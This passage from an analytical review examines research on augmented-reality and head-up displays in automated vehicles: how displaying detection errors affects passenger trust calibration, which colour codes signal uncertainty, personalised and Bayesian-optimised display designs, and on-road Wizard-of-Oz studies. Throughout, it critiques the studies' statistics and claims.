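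More recent evidence is consistent with Helldin and colleagues' findings. Jansen and colleagues report that Peintner and colleagues (2022) displayed a car's confidence about pedestrian crossings as either a bar or a percentage, and that both lowered trust and made people take longer to interact with the car.

### Measuring calibration with two invented passengers

To measure calibration, researchers have to ask about trust in a form they can compare with the car's actual performance. For example, they can ask "How many of the next 100 pedestrians will the car detect?" and compare the answer with the car's detection rate, which they cannot do with a trust rating of 3.5 out of 5.

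Amir and Bea, two invented passengers, answer this question about a car whose software detects 70 of every 100 pedestrians. This hit rate is unrealistically low to keep the arithmetic simple. They then watch a film that shows both the detections and the misses, and answer again. The last column shows how they might have answered if the misses had been edited out of the film.

| | Before | After seeing the errors | After an edited film without errors |
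|---|---|---|---|
| Amir's estimate | 95 | 75 | 98 |
| Bea's estimate | 55 | 65 | 90 |
| Average estimate | 75 | 70 | 94 |
| Amir's distance from 70 | 25 | 5 | 28 |
| Bea's distance from 70 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Average distance from 70 | 20 | 5 | 24 |

Seeing the errors lowers average confidence by 5 points, but the estimates are then off by an average of 5 points instead of 20. The edited film makes both passengers more confident and less accurate, yet it would look better in a study that reported only average trust.

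As with the four passengers in the earlier example, the average alone can mislead. The first average, 75, is close to the true rate only because Amir's overestimate and Bea's underestimate partly cancel out. Researchers should therefore average each person's distance from the true rate. They should also repeat the test with better software, in line with Colley and colleagues' advice to compare cars of different ability. Finally, they would need a question about false detections, because software that marked every object as a pedestrian would have a perfect hit rate.

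The three-day study by Jansen and colleagues shows why such a measure is necessary. By the third day, viewers trusted the car more and felt safer, with average perceived safety rising from 0.94 to 1.60 on the scale from -3 to +3. The recognition software did not change, so if viewers' trust was about right on the first day, it was too high on the third. They may equally have started with too little trust.

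### Trust that followed the fog

*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, came closer to measuring calibration by asking drivers about their trust repeatedly as conditions changed. Its 34 participants rode for 20 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway while searching for targets on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility from about 1,000 metres to about 90 and made the car's sensors less reliable.

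Only one of the two groups of drivers saw an animated heartbeat in the instrument cluster. It ran at 50 beats per minute in clear weather and 140 in the thickest fog, and the display flashed red when the rate increased. The experimenter asked drivers several times during the study to rate, as a percentage, their current trust in the car's ability to drive safely.

Trust changed with visibility in the group with the heartbeat. The other drivers could see the fog too, but it did not significantly affect their trust or how fast they worked on the tablet. Just before the car requested a takeover in thick fog, drivers with the heartbeat spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than they had in clear weather. After the request, they swerved less sharply than the other group, and their shortest time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.64 seconds.

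In Lee and See's terms, this is good evidence of resolution, because trust followed differences in the car's capability. It is weaker evidence of calibration, because Kunze and colleagues did not measure how often the car would fail at each level of visibility, so there was no true percentage to compare the answers with. Drivers who had just seen a number on the display may also have based their answers on it.

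The heartbeat display also took effort to use. Drivers who had it spent 12 per cent of their time before the takeover request looking at it, and they rated the whole drive as more effortful. Even in clear weather, they completed fewer searches than the other group because they kept checking whether the heartbeat had changed. Placing the information over the road would at least keep their eyes near the traffic.

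### Colours that people put in order

In their 2018 study, Kunze and colleagues looked for the best way to show uncertainty in an overlay on the road. They gave 46 people still pictures of a road with coloured overlays. For some participants, the overlay represented the car's steering, and for others its braking and accelerating. For each of 11 visual codes, including hue, size, transparency and flashing, participants sorted three versions of the overlay from least to most urgent, then rated how suitable the code was.

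The table shows the four codes people liked best, with the steering result first in each cell. A consistency score of 1 means everyone sorted the pictures in the same order, and 0.5 means they did not agree on a direction.

| Code | Consistency (0.5 to 1) | Suitability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hue, from blue through purple to red | 0.96 / 0.99 | 83 / 79 |
| Transparency | 0.91 / 0.87 | 68 / 59 |
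| Flashing rate | 0.90 / 0.90 | 66 / 59 |
| Saturation | 0.96 / 0.93 | 65 / 58 |

Hue did best on both measures, while some other codes were barely better than chance. Overlay graininess, for instance, scored only 0.52 for braking and accelerating.

Participants sorted by urgency because people in a pilot study had struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability. The results therefore show which colours look urgent, and a driver might see a red road as dangerous without realising that the car is unsure how to steer. For size, lightness, saturation and sharpness, participants also chose the opposite order to that found in earlier research on showing uncertainty on maps. Kunze and colleagues explain that map readers should rely less on an uncertain area, whereas drivers need to pay more attention to an uncertain car.

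Participants also saw all three levels side by side, whereas a driver sees one at a time and has to remember what purple means. Transparency may be less suitable in a moving vehicle than these scores suggest, since fading made the car's behaviour harder to understand in most of the path designs that Colley and colleagues tested in 2023. Hue has a different problem, because many displays already use it for something else. If red already means "pedestrian", using it to mean "uncertain" as well would confuse people.

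Kunze and colleagues wanted separate graphics for steering and braking because research they cite shows that when people use several automated aids, one unreliable aid can make them distrust the reliable ones. Separate graphics might let a driver doubt the steering in a bend but still rely on the brakes. They also give the driver more to monitor. Kunze warns in his doctoral thesis that workload needs particular attention when a display shows uncertainty separately for each function.

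### Highlights that disappear

In *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*, Dikmen (2017) tested how people respond to a missing detection on an otherwise reliable display. Twenty people watched seven motorway films of about three minutes each and could play a word game on a tablet during the films. They sat at a steering wheel that did not control the car. Dikmen told them that the car might fail to detect objects and that they were responsible for safety.

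One film had no graphics, and the others used three designs, each shown with and without a failure. The simplest design marked the vehicle ahead in yellow, the second also marked vehicles in other lanes in blue, and the third added enlarged road signs. In the films with a failure, the marking on the vehicle ahead was missing once, for about 20 seconds on average.

Dikmen's results only weakly support the claim in the abstract that drivers adjust their trust better when augmented reality shows what the car has detected. Overall trust did not differ significantly between films with and without a failure (p = .08). Of the six questions in the trust score, only the one about being wary of the system changed significantly, from 2.54 to 2.75 out of 5 (p = .036). Suspicion rose by a similar amount but just missed significance. Both changes are in the right direction for calibration, but one result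 at p = .036 among six questions could easily be due to chance.

The comparison with the plain film was clearer. When the display worked, trust was higher with the fullest design than without graphics (p = .01), although the car drove just as safely in every film. A reliable display may therefore raise trust more noticeably than one failure lowers it. The missing marking also had no consequences, because a person had driven the car for the recording and it never came close to a collision, so participants could reasonably have concluded that the fault was in the display.

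The graphics did not significantly affect self-rated situation awareness, workload or performance on the word game. Dikmen concludes that the graphics brought no major safety benefit, but the films contained no hazards, so there was no accident for the graphics to prevent.

### Detailed explanations with many errors

Raw recognition errors probably worry passengers most when there are many of them. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, studied this with spoken explanations rather than augmented-reality graphics. Thirty-nine people wearing virtual-reality headsets took three rides of about four minutes each, in varying order, in a simulated Level 4 car. They could not take control but could press a button when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

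On one ride, the explanations were vague. The voice called every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". On the other two rides it gave details, for example that the car was stopping because a cyclist had stopped in its lane. On one of these two rides, only one of the 22 explanations was wrong: the voice called a car a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong. For example, the voice described a green light as switched off and a pedestrian as a cyclist. The car drove correctly on all three rides.

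| Measure | Vague | Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

When the explanations were detailed, perceived safety was significantly lower with many errors than with one. Anxiety was higher with many errors than with one error or with vague explanations. The urge to take over was significantly stronger with many errors than with vague explanations, but the difference from one error was not significant.

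Omeiza and colleagues also state in their abstract that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but their tests do not support this. Perceived safety did not differ significantly between the vague ride and either of the detailed rides, and it averaged only 0.04 points lower on the vague ride than on the ride with one error.

Passengers who hear only vague explanations cannot adjust their trust to the quality of the recognition, because a voice that says "vehicle" for vans, cars and motorcycles sounds the same whether the software confuses them 5 or 50 per cent of the time. Omeiza and colleagues left the error rate undefined for the ride with vague explanations, so they did not test this directly. Vague wording could still protect passengers from worry, and one participant felt that the car understood its surroundings better when it used general terms.

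A designer of an augmented-reality display could use broad categories to hide many harmless recognition errors while leaving the serious ones visible. In the Ulm films, pedestrians and cyclists were both red, and cars and vans were both blue, so the colors would not have shown that the software had misclassified a pedestrian as a cyclist or a car as a van. Viewers could still see when the software missed someone completely, which matters more for safety than whether it labels a vehicle a car or a van.

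### When lower trust is the better outcome

It is unclear whether passengers on the ride with many errors were right to feel less safe. The car obeyed every traffic rule and avoided every collision, so their ride was no more dangerous than the others. But a real car that misidentified half of what it detected would be alarming, even after four good minutes, because cyclists and pedestrians move differently, and mistaking a green light for one that is switched off could cause trouble at the next junction. The passengers therefore rated that ride as less safe than it was, though they may have judged the car reasonably.

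Lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted the car too much before and the errors they see reveal something about how it drives. Neither is guaranteed, since a nervous passenger may already trust the car too little, and raw camera output may understate what the whole car can detect.

Lowering trust is most justified for people who may have to drive. In thick fog, drivers with the heartbeat display trusted the car less, watched the road more and left more time before a potential collision. If the display had kept their trust high, they would probably have continued searching the tablet.

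Omeiza and colleagues point out that information about errors is useful to remote operators, who can take control, and to developers, who can improve the software, but they question whether passengers benefit from hearing about minor errors. A Level 4 passenger cannot use the information in either way. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking the car's decisions. Showing errors could even increase the risk of an accident if it makes people avoid a car that drives more safely than they do.

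Knowing the car's limits can still help passengers decide whether to ride. Someone who learns that a service recognises cyclists poorly in fog can take the train on foggy mornings. A summary before the trip might inform that decision as well as watching the errors during the ride, and would cause less anxiety.

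## Displays adjusted to the individual passenger

People disagree about how much a car should show them. In the three-day study by Jansen and colleagues, 25 of the 50 viewers wrote comments. Nine complained about too many colours or too much flicker, and one of them reported headaches. Four wanted more information, such as the car's intended path. Driving style may also affect how people respond to a complex HUD, so a display designed for the average person could suit few individuals.

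One solution is to let people arrange the display themselves. Another is to have software search for a good design, using each person's ratings.

### Email in the middle of the windshield

Riegler and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Personalized 3D Augmented Reality Windshield Displays*, let 24 people lay out the windshield display of a simulated Level 3 car in virtual reality. The participants came from a university and averaged 27 years old. They placed windows for warnings, vehicle information, work, entertainment and social media, and chose each window's size, opacity and apparent distance. These windows share the windshield with annotations and can cover both the annotations and the road.

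People mostly put warnings at the bottom of the driver's side, about 2 metres away and about 80 per cent opaque. They gave work, entertainment and social media the largest windows, in the centre and about 12 metres away. In another version, where all the content had to share one window, people on average made it 35 per cent of the windshield's width and 70 per cent of its height, or about a quarter of its area. They centred it and made it 63 per cent opaque, although a Level 3 driver may suddenly need to see the road behind it.

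During each drive, participants judged whether sentences made sense, until a takeover request gave them about five seconds to avoid an accident ahead. When the display had several windows, they took over after an average of 2.45 seconds with their own layout and 3.36 seconds with a standard one (p = .025). Perhaps they responded faster because they knew where they had put the warning. The software also faded out all other content when the request appeared, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an email covers a hazard that the car has missed.

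Personal layouts did worse in manual driving. In *Personalizing Content Presentation on Large 3D Head-Up Displays*, Haeuslschmid, Ren and colleagues (2019) found that most drivers' own layouts gave too little weight to safety, and that drivers responded better with one standard layout. A manual driver always needs to see the road, and no software clears the display from the windshield just before a hazard appears.

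Riegler and colleagues also asked participants how they would change their layout for a Level 5 car. Participants enlarged the work and entertainment windows, made them more opaque, and removed the warnings or moved them to the edge. Passengers who want to work or watch films may therefore want few annotations or none, though some participants worried about motion sickness if they could not see turns coming.

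### Searching for a design step by step

Adjusting a full set of annotations by hand is harder. *OptiCarVis* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with 16 settings. Seven switches control the detection colours, pedestrian icons, other vehicles' predicted paths, the planned path, the area covered by roadside sensors, outlines of hidden cars, and a panel with the speed, time and destination. Nine sliders control size and opacity. Even if each slider had only five positions, there would be 250 million possible designs.

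OptiCarVis searches them with *multi-objective Bayesian optimisation*, which repeats four steps:

1. Try a design. The software chooses the settings, and the passenger watches a 33-second simulated ride.
2. Collect ratings. The passenger rates cognitive load, trust, predictability, perceived safety, acceptance and visual appeal. The software converts the ratings to a common range and reverses cognitive load, so that higher is always better.
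3. Update a model. From all the ratings so far, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts how the passenger would rate other designs and how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is small for designs similar to those the passenger has rated and large for very different ones.
4. Propose the next design. The software looks for the design with the best prospect of improving on the results so far. This may be a variation on a successful design or something quite different that could turn out better.

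*Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) explains that researchers use this method because it needs fewer ratings than the alternatives, and each rating takes time. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) points out that the results depend heavily on the quality of those ratings. If a passenger rates the same design 3 in one round and 4 in the next, the software may treat a change of mood as an improvement in the display.

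### A Pareto front with three designs

A design that raises trust may also increase cognitive load, so there may be no single best design. Suppose a passenger has rated three:

| Design | Trust (1 to 5, higher is better) | Cognitive load (1 to 20, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.5 | 12 |
| Medium | 3.2 | 9 |
| Sparse | 3.5 | 6 |

The sparse design rates better than the medium one on both trust and load, so there is no reason to choose the medium one. The full design scores one point higher than the sparse one on trust but adds six points of load. The sparse and full designs form the *Pareto front*, the set of designs tried so far for which switching to any other would worsen at least one rating.

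The software measures progress by the area between the front and the worst possible ratings, which are 1 for trust and 20 for load. The full design covers 3.5 × 8 = 28 units and the sparse one 2.5 × 14 = 35. They overlap by 20, so together they cover 43. A new design with a trust rating of 4 and a load of 8 would increase the area to 45. In step 4, the software proposes the design with the largest expected increase in area. With six ratings instead of two, it measures a six-dimensional volume in the same way.

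Someone still has to choose the passenger's design from those on the Pareto front, because the calculation does not determine whether a one-point gain in trust justifies a six-point increase in cognitive load.

### Optimised displays against fixed ones

Jansen and colleagues tested OptiCarVis online with 117 people in the United States, divided into six groups. One group saw no graphics, another saw the average of eight experts' designs, and a third designed their own display. The software optimised the display for the other three groups, starting from random designs, the experts' average design or the person's own design. The graphics showed no recognition errors, but the researchers told participants only that the car "attempts to assess the situation".

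A dash marks an average that Jansen and colleagues give only in a chart.

| Group | People | Cognitive load (1 to 20) | Trust (1 to 5) | Perceived safety (-3 to +3) | Predictability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graphics | 21 | – | – | – | 3.08 |
| Experts' average design | 19 | 9.76 | 3.04 | -0.25 | 3.10 |
| Own design | 19 | 9.03 | – | -0.70 | 3.38 |
| Optimised from random designs | 18 | 6.71 | 3.94 | 1.32 | 4.03 |
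| Optimised from experts' design | 22 | 6.12 | 3.95 | 0.95 | 3.84 |
| Optimised from own design | 18 | 6.72 | – | 0.74 | – |

All three optimised groups reported significantly lower load than the groups with fixed designs. The optimised groups that started from random designs or from the experts' design also reported significantly higher trust than the group with the experts' fixed design. Compared with no graphics, however, only predictability improved significantly. Jansen and colleagues state in their abstract that OptiCarVis significantly improved acceptance, but their results show no significant difference (p = .073).

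The fixed designs may have been easy to beat. The experts disagreed about several settings, including whether to show the planned path, and a design that averages conflicting preferences may please nobody. People who made their own display switched on nearly everything and preferred fairly opaque graphics, but they felt less safe with it than any other group with a reported average. In the optimised groups, many of the graphics ended up off. One participant felt more comfortable seeing little of what the car was "thinking". Optimisation may therefore have worked largely by removing clutter, which would explain why it clearly outperformed busy displays but had little advantage over a plain windshield.

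The comparison also favoured the optimised groups in two ways. Jansen and colleagues analysed every rating on each person's Pareto front for these groups, a set that excludes designs the person rated worse than another on every measure. People with a fixed display had no poor ratings to leave out. Several ratings from one person are also not independent. The reported effect sizes imply that the main tests used roughly 360 ratings from 117 people, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

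People in the optimised groups also had more practice. Those who started from random designs could see the same 33-second ride up to 15 times, while those with a fixed display took one three-minute ride. That repetition could by itself make the car seem more predictable, and predictability was the only measure on which optimised displays clearly scored better than no graphics.

Jansen and colleagues reply that everyone took a final three-minute ride on an unfamiliar route, and that the design kept changing between the short rides. But the ratings on the Pareto fronts appear to come from the short rides, so the unfamiliar route does little to answer the objection. They suggest giving the other groups more rides in future work, which would be a better test.

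### Three days with and without further optimisation

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* followed 74 people over three days, using the same simulated Level 4 car, 16 settings and six starting conditions. The first day's data appear to come from the OptiCarVis experiment, so this is probably a follow-up of returning participants rather than an independent replication. People who disliked the displays may have been less likely to come back.

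One passage of the paper reports 20 rounds of optimisation on the first day, but the detailed procedure lists 15 for people who started from random designs and 10 for those who started from an existing design. After the first day, the researchers randomly split everyone who had graphics into two groups. One group kept the same display. For the other, the software ran one more round of optimisation each day, including for people who had started with a fixed design. Everyone took one three-minute ride a day on the second and third days.

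The table shows daily averages for the group with continued optimisation. The last column shows whether the change over time differed significantly between people with and without continued optimisation.

| Measure | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total change | Different change over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load (1 to 20) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | -2.9 | Yes (p = .021) |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 | +0.4 | No (p ≈ .08) |
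| Perceived safety (-3 to +3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 | Yes (p = .044) |

The other group kept the same display without further optimisation. Load fell less steeply in this group and perceived safety stayed almost level, though the daily averages for these measures appear only in charts. The group also found the display less useful and less attractive as the days went on.

The researchers report a large overall difference in trust between the groups (p < .001), but the comparison averages all three days, including the first, when both groups were still treated the same. The effect of continuing to optimise is the difference in how the groups changed after that day, which was not significant for trust. The evidence for lower load and greater perceived safety is better, though p = .044 is not strong when the researchers tested seven measures.

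The reported statistics imply that about 30 people continued optimising, 30 kept their display and 14 had no graphics. Each of the five starting conditions with graphics therefore had about 12 people, or about six once the researchers split them into those who continued optimising and those who kept their display. By a rough calculation, two groups of 30 give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. With 12 people per group, the same chance requires a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, or more after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about continuing to optimise, but very little about which starting point is best.

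Starting from random designs led to significantly higher trust and perceived safety than the experts' design did. The researchers found no reliable advantage in starting from the experts' design or the person's own. Starting from an existing design may still save time, since people who started from the experts' design made about 95 per cent of their first-day progress within roughly seven ratings.

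### A better design, familiarity or a sense of ownership

Most of the fall in load came between the first and second days, after only one extra round. One new design seems unlikely to have caused such a large fall, since the software had already had 10 or 15 rounds to improve the display for many of these people. The researchers acknowledge that part of the benefit probably came from novelty and repeated exposure, and they make no claims about use over weeks or months.

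Familiarity can raise ratings without any adjustment. In the three-day study by Jansen and colleagues, where the overlay did not adapt to the viewer, trust and perceived safety rose by about as much as they did with continued optimisation, although the films and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. Cognitive load did not change. Trust does not always rise with experience. It stayed stable over five days in a simulator study by Large and colleagues, which Jansen and colleagues cite.

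The group that kept the same display is a better control for familiarity, because both groups took the same rides, but it does not control for variety. People may stay interested in a display that changes each day and get bored with one that doesn't, which would fit the falling ratings of the unchanged display's usefulness and appearance.

People may also favour a display they feel they helped to make. In the OptiCarVis experiment, the researchers did not tell participants that their ratings shaped the design, and feelings of ownership did not differ significantly between the groups. In the three-day experiment, ratings of ownership averaged 6.0 out of 7 with continued optimisation and 3.8 without it, but only about 15 people gave complete answers. Anyone who gives a low rating and then sees the display change could guess that their rating caused the change.

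To separate these explanations, researchers could pair each passenger with another who sees the same sequence of designs. Both would rate every ride, but only the first person's ratings would guide the software. Both passengers would have the same practice, variety and reason to feel involved, so any advantage for the first person would come from fitting the display to them. Researchers could also ask passengers to compare their final design with another passenger's without telling them which is which.

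### The problem with trust as a target

An optimiser designed to maximise trust ratings will favour settings that raise trust, even if the car is unreliable. Suppose the car often misses cyclists and the detection colours show this. If the passenger gives lower ratings when the colours are on, the software will learn to switch them off. The passenger will then trust the car more only because the display no longer shows its mistakes.

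This could not happen in the OptiCarVis simulation, where the graphics made no errors, but the method has no safeguard against it. The software treats a perfect trust rating as a success regardless of how good the car is. It stops early if a passenger gives every measure a perfect rating, as 12 people did.

Jansen and colleagues recognise in *OptiCarVis* that both overtrust and undertrust cause problems, but they still aim to maximise trust. In response to a broader safety concern, they note that designers can restrict the search, as the team did by fixing the graphics' positions to prevent overlap. The three-day experiment's researchers acknowledge that they did not measure actual safety, situation awareness or takeover performance, and that an optimised design could change how people monitor the car. They add that safety rules may require a more uniform display.

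In Jansen and colleagues' study of the unadjusted overlay, some viewers wanted to remove the flickering pedestrian icons. The researchers argue that this preference does not justify leaving out accurate information about uncertainty, because passengers need it to calibrate their trust. They also suggest using optimisation to personalise such information. This is compatible with their argument only if the software cannot switch off the information that shows the car's limits. It could still adjust the size and opacity of the graphics, within a range that keeps them visible.

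The software could minimise the gap between how often the passenger thinks the car detects pedestrians and how often it actually does. This would be a better target than maximum trust, but it requires a reliable figure for the detection rate in the conditions of the ride, which is much harder to obtain than a rating from 1 to 5.

Too much trust does not make the current ride more dangerous for a Level 4 passenger who cannot intervene, so it may be reasonable to adjust the display for comfort once other evidence shows that the car is safe. Doing the same for a supervising driver would be risky, because the driver might stop checking the road.

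## Tests in moving vehicles

Most of the ratings described so far came from people who were not in a moving vehicle. They watched films, wore headsets or sat in simulators, so they could not be hurt in a crash, rarely felt the car brake, and never saw the display in sunlight. Experiments on real roads are rarer, and even these often simulate part of the automated vehicle. For example, a hidden person may do the driving, or a television may replace the windshield.

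### What films and simulators leave out

A filmed ride can look realistic without exposing participants to risk. Flohr (2023), in *Context-Based Prototyping of Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, projected street films around 31 participants seated in an office. They rated the realism of the ride at about 4 out of 5, and three felt an urge to move with the picture, but one said they had always known it was fake. *Display in the Air* (2024), a study of navigation with AR glasses, cites research by Detjen and colleagues in which participants reported low realism and only medium involvement in simulated driving.

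Passengers in a moving vehicle can check the display against the motion they feel. They feel the car brake, so they notice if a warning comes too late. Looking at a screen while the car is moving can also make them sick, which researchers cannot observe in a study at a desk.

Movement also misaligns graphics on a real windshield. Suppose a display draws a stop line on the road 30 metres ahead of a passenger whose eyes are 1.2 metres above the ground. If the nose of the car dips by 1 degree during braking and the display does not correct for this, the line appears only 21 metres ahead. Turning causes sideways errors. In a car that turns by 20 degrees per second, a display delay of a tenth of a second shifts a graphic by 2 degrees, so a box around a pedestrian 30 metres away is about a metre off.

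Films also leave out boredom, because experimenters choose busy streets. A commuter may travel for hours with no reason to look at the display. Flohr's road experiment did not test long, uneventful rides either, because each ride lasted about ten minutes.

### Boxes on a television and a hidden driver

For that experiment, 30 people aged 20 to 70 rode through a city in the back of an electric minivan. A curtain hid the front seats, and a 43-inch television in front of it showed live video from a windshield camera. A person did all the driving, but Flohr told passengers that the van drove itself and that this person was a safety driver required by law. This is called a *Wizard-of-Oz* study, in which a person secretly does what participants believe a machine is doing. Afterwards, 22 of the 30 said they had believed the van drove itself.

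A small computer in the van ran a recognition network on the video and drew coloured boxes in real time. Each participant took three rides, in varying order. One ride showed only the video and the message "System: OK". Another added a status bar that counted the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic signs detected, and the third also added the boxes. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

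| Measure | Video only | Status bar | Status bar and boxes | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 | .17 |
| Felt safe | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | .51 |
| Understandability | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 | < .001 |
| Nausea | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | .025 |

The boxes made the car easier to understand but did not significantly change trust or perceived safety. Passengers had significantly more nausea with the boxes than with the status bar alone, but not significantly more than with the plain video. Flohr did not measure cognitive load, but passengers called the boxes annoying, irritating or distracting in 16 of the 30 sessions. Half the passengers liked the version with boxes best, and a third liked it least.

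Passengers watched the road on television in all three versions, so the experiment does not show how an overlay compares with an ordinary windshield. The television avoided parallax but not glare. Six passengers mentioned that direct sunlight had overexposed the video.

The boxes also had no connection with the driving. Passengers in 12 sessions mentioned late or missing detections, and one noticed that the car had braked for a traffic light before the display recognised it. In a car that drove itself, this could mean that the car had detected more than it displayed. Here, the driver had seen the light before the software detected it. Flohr had told passengers that the display used its own camera and was an early prototype, so they had good reason not to blame the car for the display's mistakes.

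The safety driver also made passengers feel less at risk. Nine said they felt safe because somebody could intervene, and a display can do little to make such passengers feel safer.

### Showing what the car perceives, and when

In *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Kim, Yeo and colleagues tested explanations for passengers in real vehicles, using mixed reality to add the graphics. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) reports that a person simulated the automation in this study, as in Flohr's experiment.

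One display showed what the car perceived, another showed its attention (the parts of the scene that most influenced the software), and a third showed both. These explanations appeared either throughout the ride or only in risky situations.

In their abstract, Kim and colleagues report that showing what the car perceived improved trust, perceived safety, situation awareness and usability without adding cognitive load, even though the display did not explain the causes of the car's behaviour. The abstract does not give the size of these effects, so readers cannot tell from it whether the gains were large enough to matter to a passenger.

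*Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* (Kim and Kim, 2025) concludes from this line of research that passengers need to understand what the car is doing rather than why. The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because the alternative to showing perception was an attention heatmap, which leaves passengers to work out the reason themselves. A sentence such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street" gives the reason directly, and similar explanations did well in virtual reality.

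Passengers in the 2023 study preferred explanations that appeared in risky traffic to a constant display, according to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*. Flohr's interviews suggest a similar preference. Twelve of his passengers wanted only hazards marked, 11 wanted only objects that affected the ride, and four wanted everything marked.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the estimated probability of traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, especially if passengers feel overwhelmed. This would reduce clutter, but a car that failed to detect a cyclist could estimate a low risk and show nothing. Two passengers in Flohr's study also pointed out that people may assume the car hasn't recognised an object if it isn't marked.

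*TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a later project by the same group, tries to predict when passengers want an explanation. Physiological signals and data on the vehicle's motion were among the most useful predictors. A film watched at a desk could not provide such data, because the viewer does not feel the car move. Yeo, a co-author of both studies, compared six driving simulators, from a screen in a laboratory to mixed reality in a moving car, and found that the moving car gave the highest fidelity and sense of presence.

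### A screen in a driverless taxi

A commercial robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, and its display shows the plans of the system actually driving the car. Xie, Wang and He (2025), in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users’ Trust and Riding Comfort*, tested such a display on 16 people in Guangzhou, China. They averaged 23 years old, had never ridden in a driverless car and were prone to carsickness. Each made the same 15-kilometre trip twice, at least three days apart.

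A screen on the headrest showed the car's planned path and the road users, traffic lights, lane markings and cones it had detected. A cover hid this information on one of the two trips. The display had no significant effect on trust (p = .3) or on how predictable the car seemed (p = .6).

The first ride affected trust more than the display did. It raised trust by an average of 0.55 points on a 7-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.88), with or without the display. The second ride brought no significant further increase. A first safe trip may therefore increase a passenger's trust more than anything shown on the screen.

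However, the test gave participants little reason to look at the display. They watched documentaries during the ride and earned more if they answered questions about them correctly. The planned path appeared only at the edge of the screen, and an experimenter reminded participants to return to the film if they became distracted. With 16 people, the study could also detect only large effects. The results suggest that showing the path on a screen offers little benefit to passengers who are busy with something else, but they are weaker evidence about passengers who look at it.

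Xie and colleagues suggest that the display might have worked better if it had explained why the car acted as it did. This conflicts with Kim and Kim's conclusion. But if passengers hardly looked at the display, the missing explanations may have made no difference.

The display may have reduced carsickness, since passengers who can see a turn coming can prepare for it. The median sickness score rose by 2.1 points with the display and 6.9 points without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .4). The display showed where the car would go but not when it would brake or accelerate, so it could not prepare passengers for every movement.

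Xie and colleagues report that the robotaxi operators Pony.ai and WeRide already show passengers the planned path. Their own study used an ordinary screen, and they leave augmented reality to future research. Some production cars have AR-HUDs for the driver. Allander and Hassan (2026), in *Interaction Design of Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays*, test-drove two such cars, the Audi Q6 e-tron and the Porsche Macan Turbo, before designing their own display.

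### Navigation arrows in a car that people drive

For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Allander and Hassan had 20 Volvo employees drive a Volvo EX90 on two real routes. The centre screen showed a map on both routes, but on only one route did drivers also have an AR-HUD, which showed lane symbols and arrows that seemed to lie on the road. A researcher in the passenger seat triggered the arrows with a keyboard, while cameras tracked the driver's eyes.

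| Measure | Without AR-HUD | With AR-HUD |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 17.7 |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 41.5 | 19.5 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 23.7 | 24.0 |
| Time spent looking at the centre screen | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| Glances at the centre screen per minute | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Time spent looking at the AR-HUD area | 42.4% | 45.8% |

Drivers looked at the centre screen for about 2.3 seconds per minute with the AR-HUD, compared with 4.8 without it. Allander and Hassan report no significance tests for these results. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations gives p ≈ .01 for the difference in workload, even if each driver's two ratings were unrelated. The benefit may be smaller for drivers who know the car, because the AR-HUD reduced workload by 14.8 points on the first route but only 7.8 on the second. The participants were also rating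 a prototype from their own employer.

Situation awareness stayed almost the same with the AR-HUD because the changes in its components nearly cancelled out. Drivers reported better understanding and lower demands, but devoted less attention. Allander and Hassan interpret the better understanding and lower demands as a sign of better awareness, although the drop in attention was nearly as large as those two changes combined.

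Drivers looked at the AR-HUD's area 42 per cent of the time even when it showed nothing, because the road lies behind it. That share rose by 3 percentage points when the arrows were displayed, but since it includes time spent looking at the road, the increase does not measure how long drivers spent reading the graphics.

The experiment also did not test whether drivers noticed unexpected hazards. In the road study by de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, drivers noticed fewer things in time as the text messages on their AR-HUD became more demanding. Such messages can use up the attention that an arrow may save by sparing drivers a glance at the map.

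These results apply only partly to automated vehicles. The arrows help drivers find the right exit, which passengers do not have to do, so much of the drop in workload would disappear. A passenger who looked down at a screen would also not make the trip more dangerous. Navigation arrows also do not show whether the car has detected a pedestrian.

The practical problems are more likely to carry over to automated vehicles. The researchers had to adjust the height of the picture for each driver, and some drivers found the lane symbols too far to the left or poorly matched to the road. Others were unsure at first what a blank display meant, and this could worry a passenger too.

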